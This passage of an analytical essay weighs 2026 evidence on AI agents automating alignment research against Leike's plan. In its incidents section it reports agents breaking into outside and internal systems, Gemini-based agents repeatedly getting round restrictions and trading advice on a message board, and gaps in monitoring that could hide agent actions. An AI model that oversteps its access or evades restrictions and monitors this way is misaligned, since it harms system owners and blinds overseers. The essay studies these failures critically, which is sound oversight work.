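The closest anyone has come to Leike's successor scenario is a smaller experiment in the same study. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 could only write training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one used around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

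Published training methods for other models have used more than a hundred times as much data, so this is an impressive result for so little work. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the final comparison used the same audit the agent had optimised for. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the gains survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agent nearly matched Anthropic's normal process on ten known problems, but it didn't produce a better-aligned model than people had.

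### Research that has no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a different kind of problem. They used the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work on tables of data. Both are relevant to Leike's plan, since his remedy for learned goals requires people to notice distribution shift.

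Each agent had six days, rented GPUs, access to the open web and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on characters a 2 and the paper on distribution shift a 1.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, and their literature reviews impressed both authors. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few detectors that didn't work and argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

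The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty rented machines without help. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues did have to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

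AI reviews of the agents' papers give some support to Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. The agents' own review tool never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds and identified many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

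Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated the distribution-shift experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found most of the same failures, though that model ran out of money in just over two days instead of leaving it unspent. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. The results so far suggest that the same model can be very good at alignment research when it has a score to improve and poor at it when it has to decide what would count as an answer.

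### 936 studies in twelve weeks

A larger experiment, published in November 2026, found a similar division of work. Agents from 35 laboratories worked together from 19 August to 12 November on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss papers before formal review. People chose the broad themes and paid for the computing, and the agents chose hypotheses, ran experiments and reviewed one another. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), the agents produced 936 studies.

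Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers, without being told which were which. They rated the agents' experiments more rigorous (9.02 out of 10, against 7.00) but the human papers more novel (7.45 against 7.05). Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

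The rigour scores are somewhat suspect because AI judges may favour the way AI systems write. In the same experiment, reviewers who ran the code behind a manuscript found errors that judging the text alone had missed. This partly answers a question Leike left open in 2022, whether people can evaluate code without running it. Reviewers seem to do noticeably worse, which is a problem if the code might be dangerous.

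People still had to sort through the 936 studies to find the ones that mattered. This is close to the work Leike expected people to do, but fewer of the studies were worth finding because the agents tended to make small variations on familiar tests.

### How independent is OpenAI's research intern?

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. All the evidence comes from OpenAI's own measurements, and most of it concerns AI research in general, not alignment.

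By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. This figure measures how much they use the agents, not how much useful research they produce, and OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably hasn't sped up as much as such figures suggest. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

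If a project has ten such tasks and each has an even chance of needing help, the chance of finishing without any help is about 0.1%. An intervention may take only a minute, but someone has to be there to make it. Leike said in 2023 that AI would have to do 99% or more of the tasks before people got most of the benefit. OpenAI's researchers still steer the work as it happens and review it afterwards.

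### Which of the 2022 safety conditions remain?

Leike had six reasons to expect the research assistant to be easier to align than a general-purpose agent, but few of them apply to the agents in these studies.

| Condition in 2022 | Research agents in 2026 | What developers use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect alignment is acceptable because people discard what they can't check | Partly kept, though tests and AI reviewers do much of the discarding | Hidden tests and a second AI that reads the code |
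| Narrow skills | Given up. The agents run on general-purpose models | No clear substitute |
| No internet, little contact with people, no arbitrary code | Given up. Agents search the web, rent machines and run code they wrote | Isolated environments, monitoring and approval of code |
| Little agency | Partly given up. People set the goal, and agents choose methods for days at a time | Limits on time and spending |
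| No persistent memory | Given up. Agents keep notes and share results on forums | Notes and logs that people can read |
| High running costs are acceptable | Kept in principle, but restrictions push work towards other models | None needed so far |

Some of these changes may have been unnecessary for scored tasks. Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they removed internet access from agents working on flattery. Removing the literature survey lowered the score by nearly nine points, and removing the forum where agents shared results lowered it by about six. Each result comes from a single run, so the figures are only suggestive.

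Leike had in mind limiting a model's unrelated skills, but Anthropic has limited its Fable 5 model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues report that the restriction was deliberate and that it kept them from testing Anthropic's strongest model. It may slow the automation of capabilities research, but it also shuts out some outside researchers who might study automated research.

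The last row of the table matters more than Leike expected, because a research assistant competes with other models for a company's computers. When OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model in August, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the decline. These figures don't separate alignment research from other work, but they show researchers moving to models with fewer restrictions.

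### What the incidents revealed about those conditions

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company found that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to train models. Anthropic also had security incidents with its models, and reported that testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It couldn't identify a single cause. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including an exercise with no permitted solution.

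That admission weakens the favourable evidence from earlier in the year. Leike's January case for improvement relied mainly on automated audits, and Chen and colleagues used such an audit to compare their agent's model with the released Opus 4.8. An audit can measure progress on the faults its designers thought of and still miss a serious one they didn't think of.

Tasks with no legitimate solution seem to be especially risky. In late October, Trajectory Labs asked 80 agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon for the answers to ten mathematics problems that didn't exist. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the agents repeatedly tried to get into a real website without permission and found ways around new restrictions. They also set up a message board where they exchanged advice. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues ran on Opus 4.8 had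 access to the open web for six days and didn't cheat in any significant way, though one accidentally published an access token. These two agents could always report a negative result, which may have helped, but two runs aren't enough to tell.

The October test counts against Leike's preference for short tasks as a safeguard, because a narrow, temporary goal was enough to lead the agents outside their limits. His other safeguard, throwing away work that people can't check, doesn't help here either, because rejecting a paper doesn't undo what the agent did while writing it.

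Monitoring now has to do much of what isolation was meant to do. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

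### Is the central bet paying off?

On an optimistic reading, AI has begun to do what Leike predicted, in the order one would expect. Agents already find useful training methods for known failures faster and more cheaply than people do, and one agent nearly matched Anthropic's normal alignment training on ten problems. Leike never expected the first assistant to be good at everything. If models keep improving, in a few years they may routinely do the research that Opus 4.8 failed at in 2026.

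The sceptical reading is that developers have automated engineering and the search for higher scores, while people still do the parts that make alignment hard. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects AI agents to take over experiments soon, because running them takes nearly the same abilities as capabilities research. Choosing the measures is harder to automate, because nobody has a reliable signal of progress. He argues that good measures will matter more if experiments come to take almost no effort.

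Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain how this could end badly even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. Developers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to judge it from indirect evidence, and people may make the same mistakes each time. Someone must also combine many results into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues share Wentworth's worry about training on human approval.

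Suppose ten studies of a model all come out favourably, and each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, ten independent results give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the model is safe. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the odds may be only 2 to 1. Agents that share training data and weights are more likely to share such an assumption, and they can produce so many studies that nobody notices it.

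The sceptical reading fits the 2026 evidence better, although "only engineering" understates what the agents did. In Anthropic's study, they chose their own methods and did no worse without a human idea to start from. But people had already decided what to fix and how to measure it, and where agents had to make those decisions themselves, the results were mostly poor or unoriginal. None of these studies shows that automated research has made a released model better aligned than it would otherwise have been. Newer models may do better, which would weaken the sceptics' case. Some people also support automation because they see no alternative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer, in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, that humanity could otherwise be "left in the dust".

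An experiment to decide between the two readings would use a problem for which nobody has built a test. Researchers could plant several undisclosed faults in a model, as the Superalignment team had meant to do with deception. They would ask agents to find the faults, decide how to measure them and train them away. Experienced people would get the same task, the same time and the same chance to revise, and reviewers wouldn't know which group had done the work. Researchers would then train both models further on unrelated tasks, and outsiders would check them for the planted faults with tests that neither group had seen.

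If the agents' model did as well as the human researchers' model, Leike's bet would be succeeding, even if the agents' papers weren't very original. If reviewers approved the agents' work but the outside tests then found that the faults remained, that would be much worse news for the plan than the two rejected NeurIPS papers, because people could see that the research in those papers was bad.
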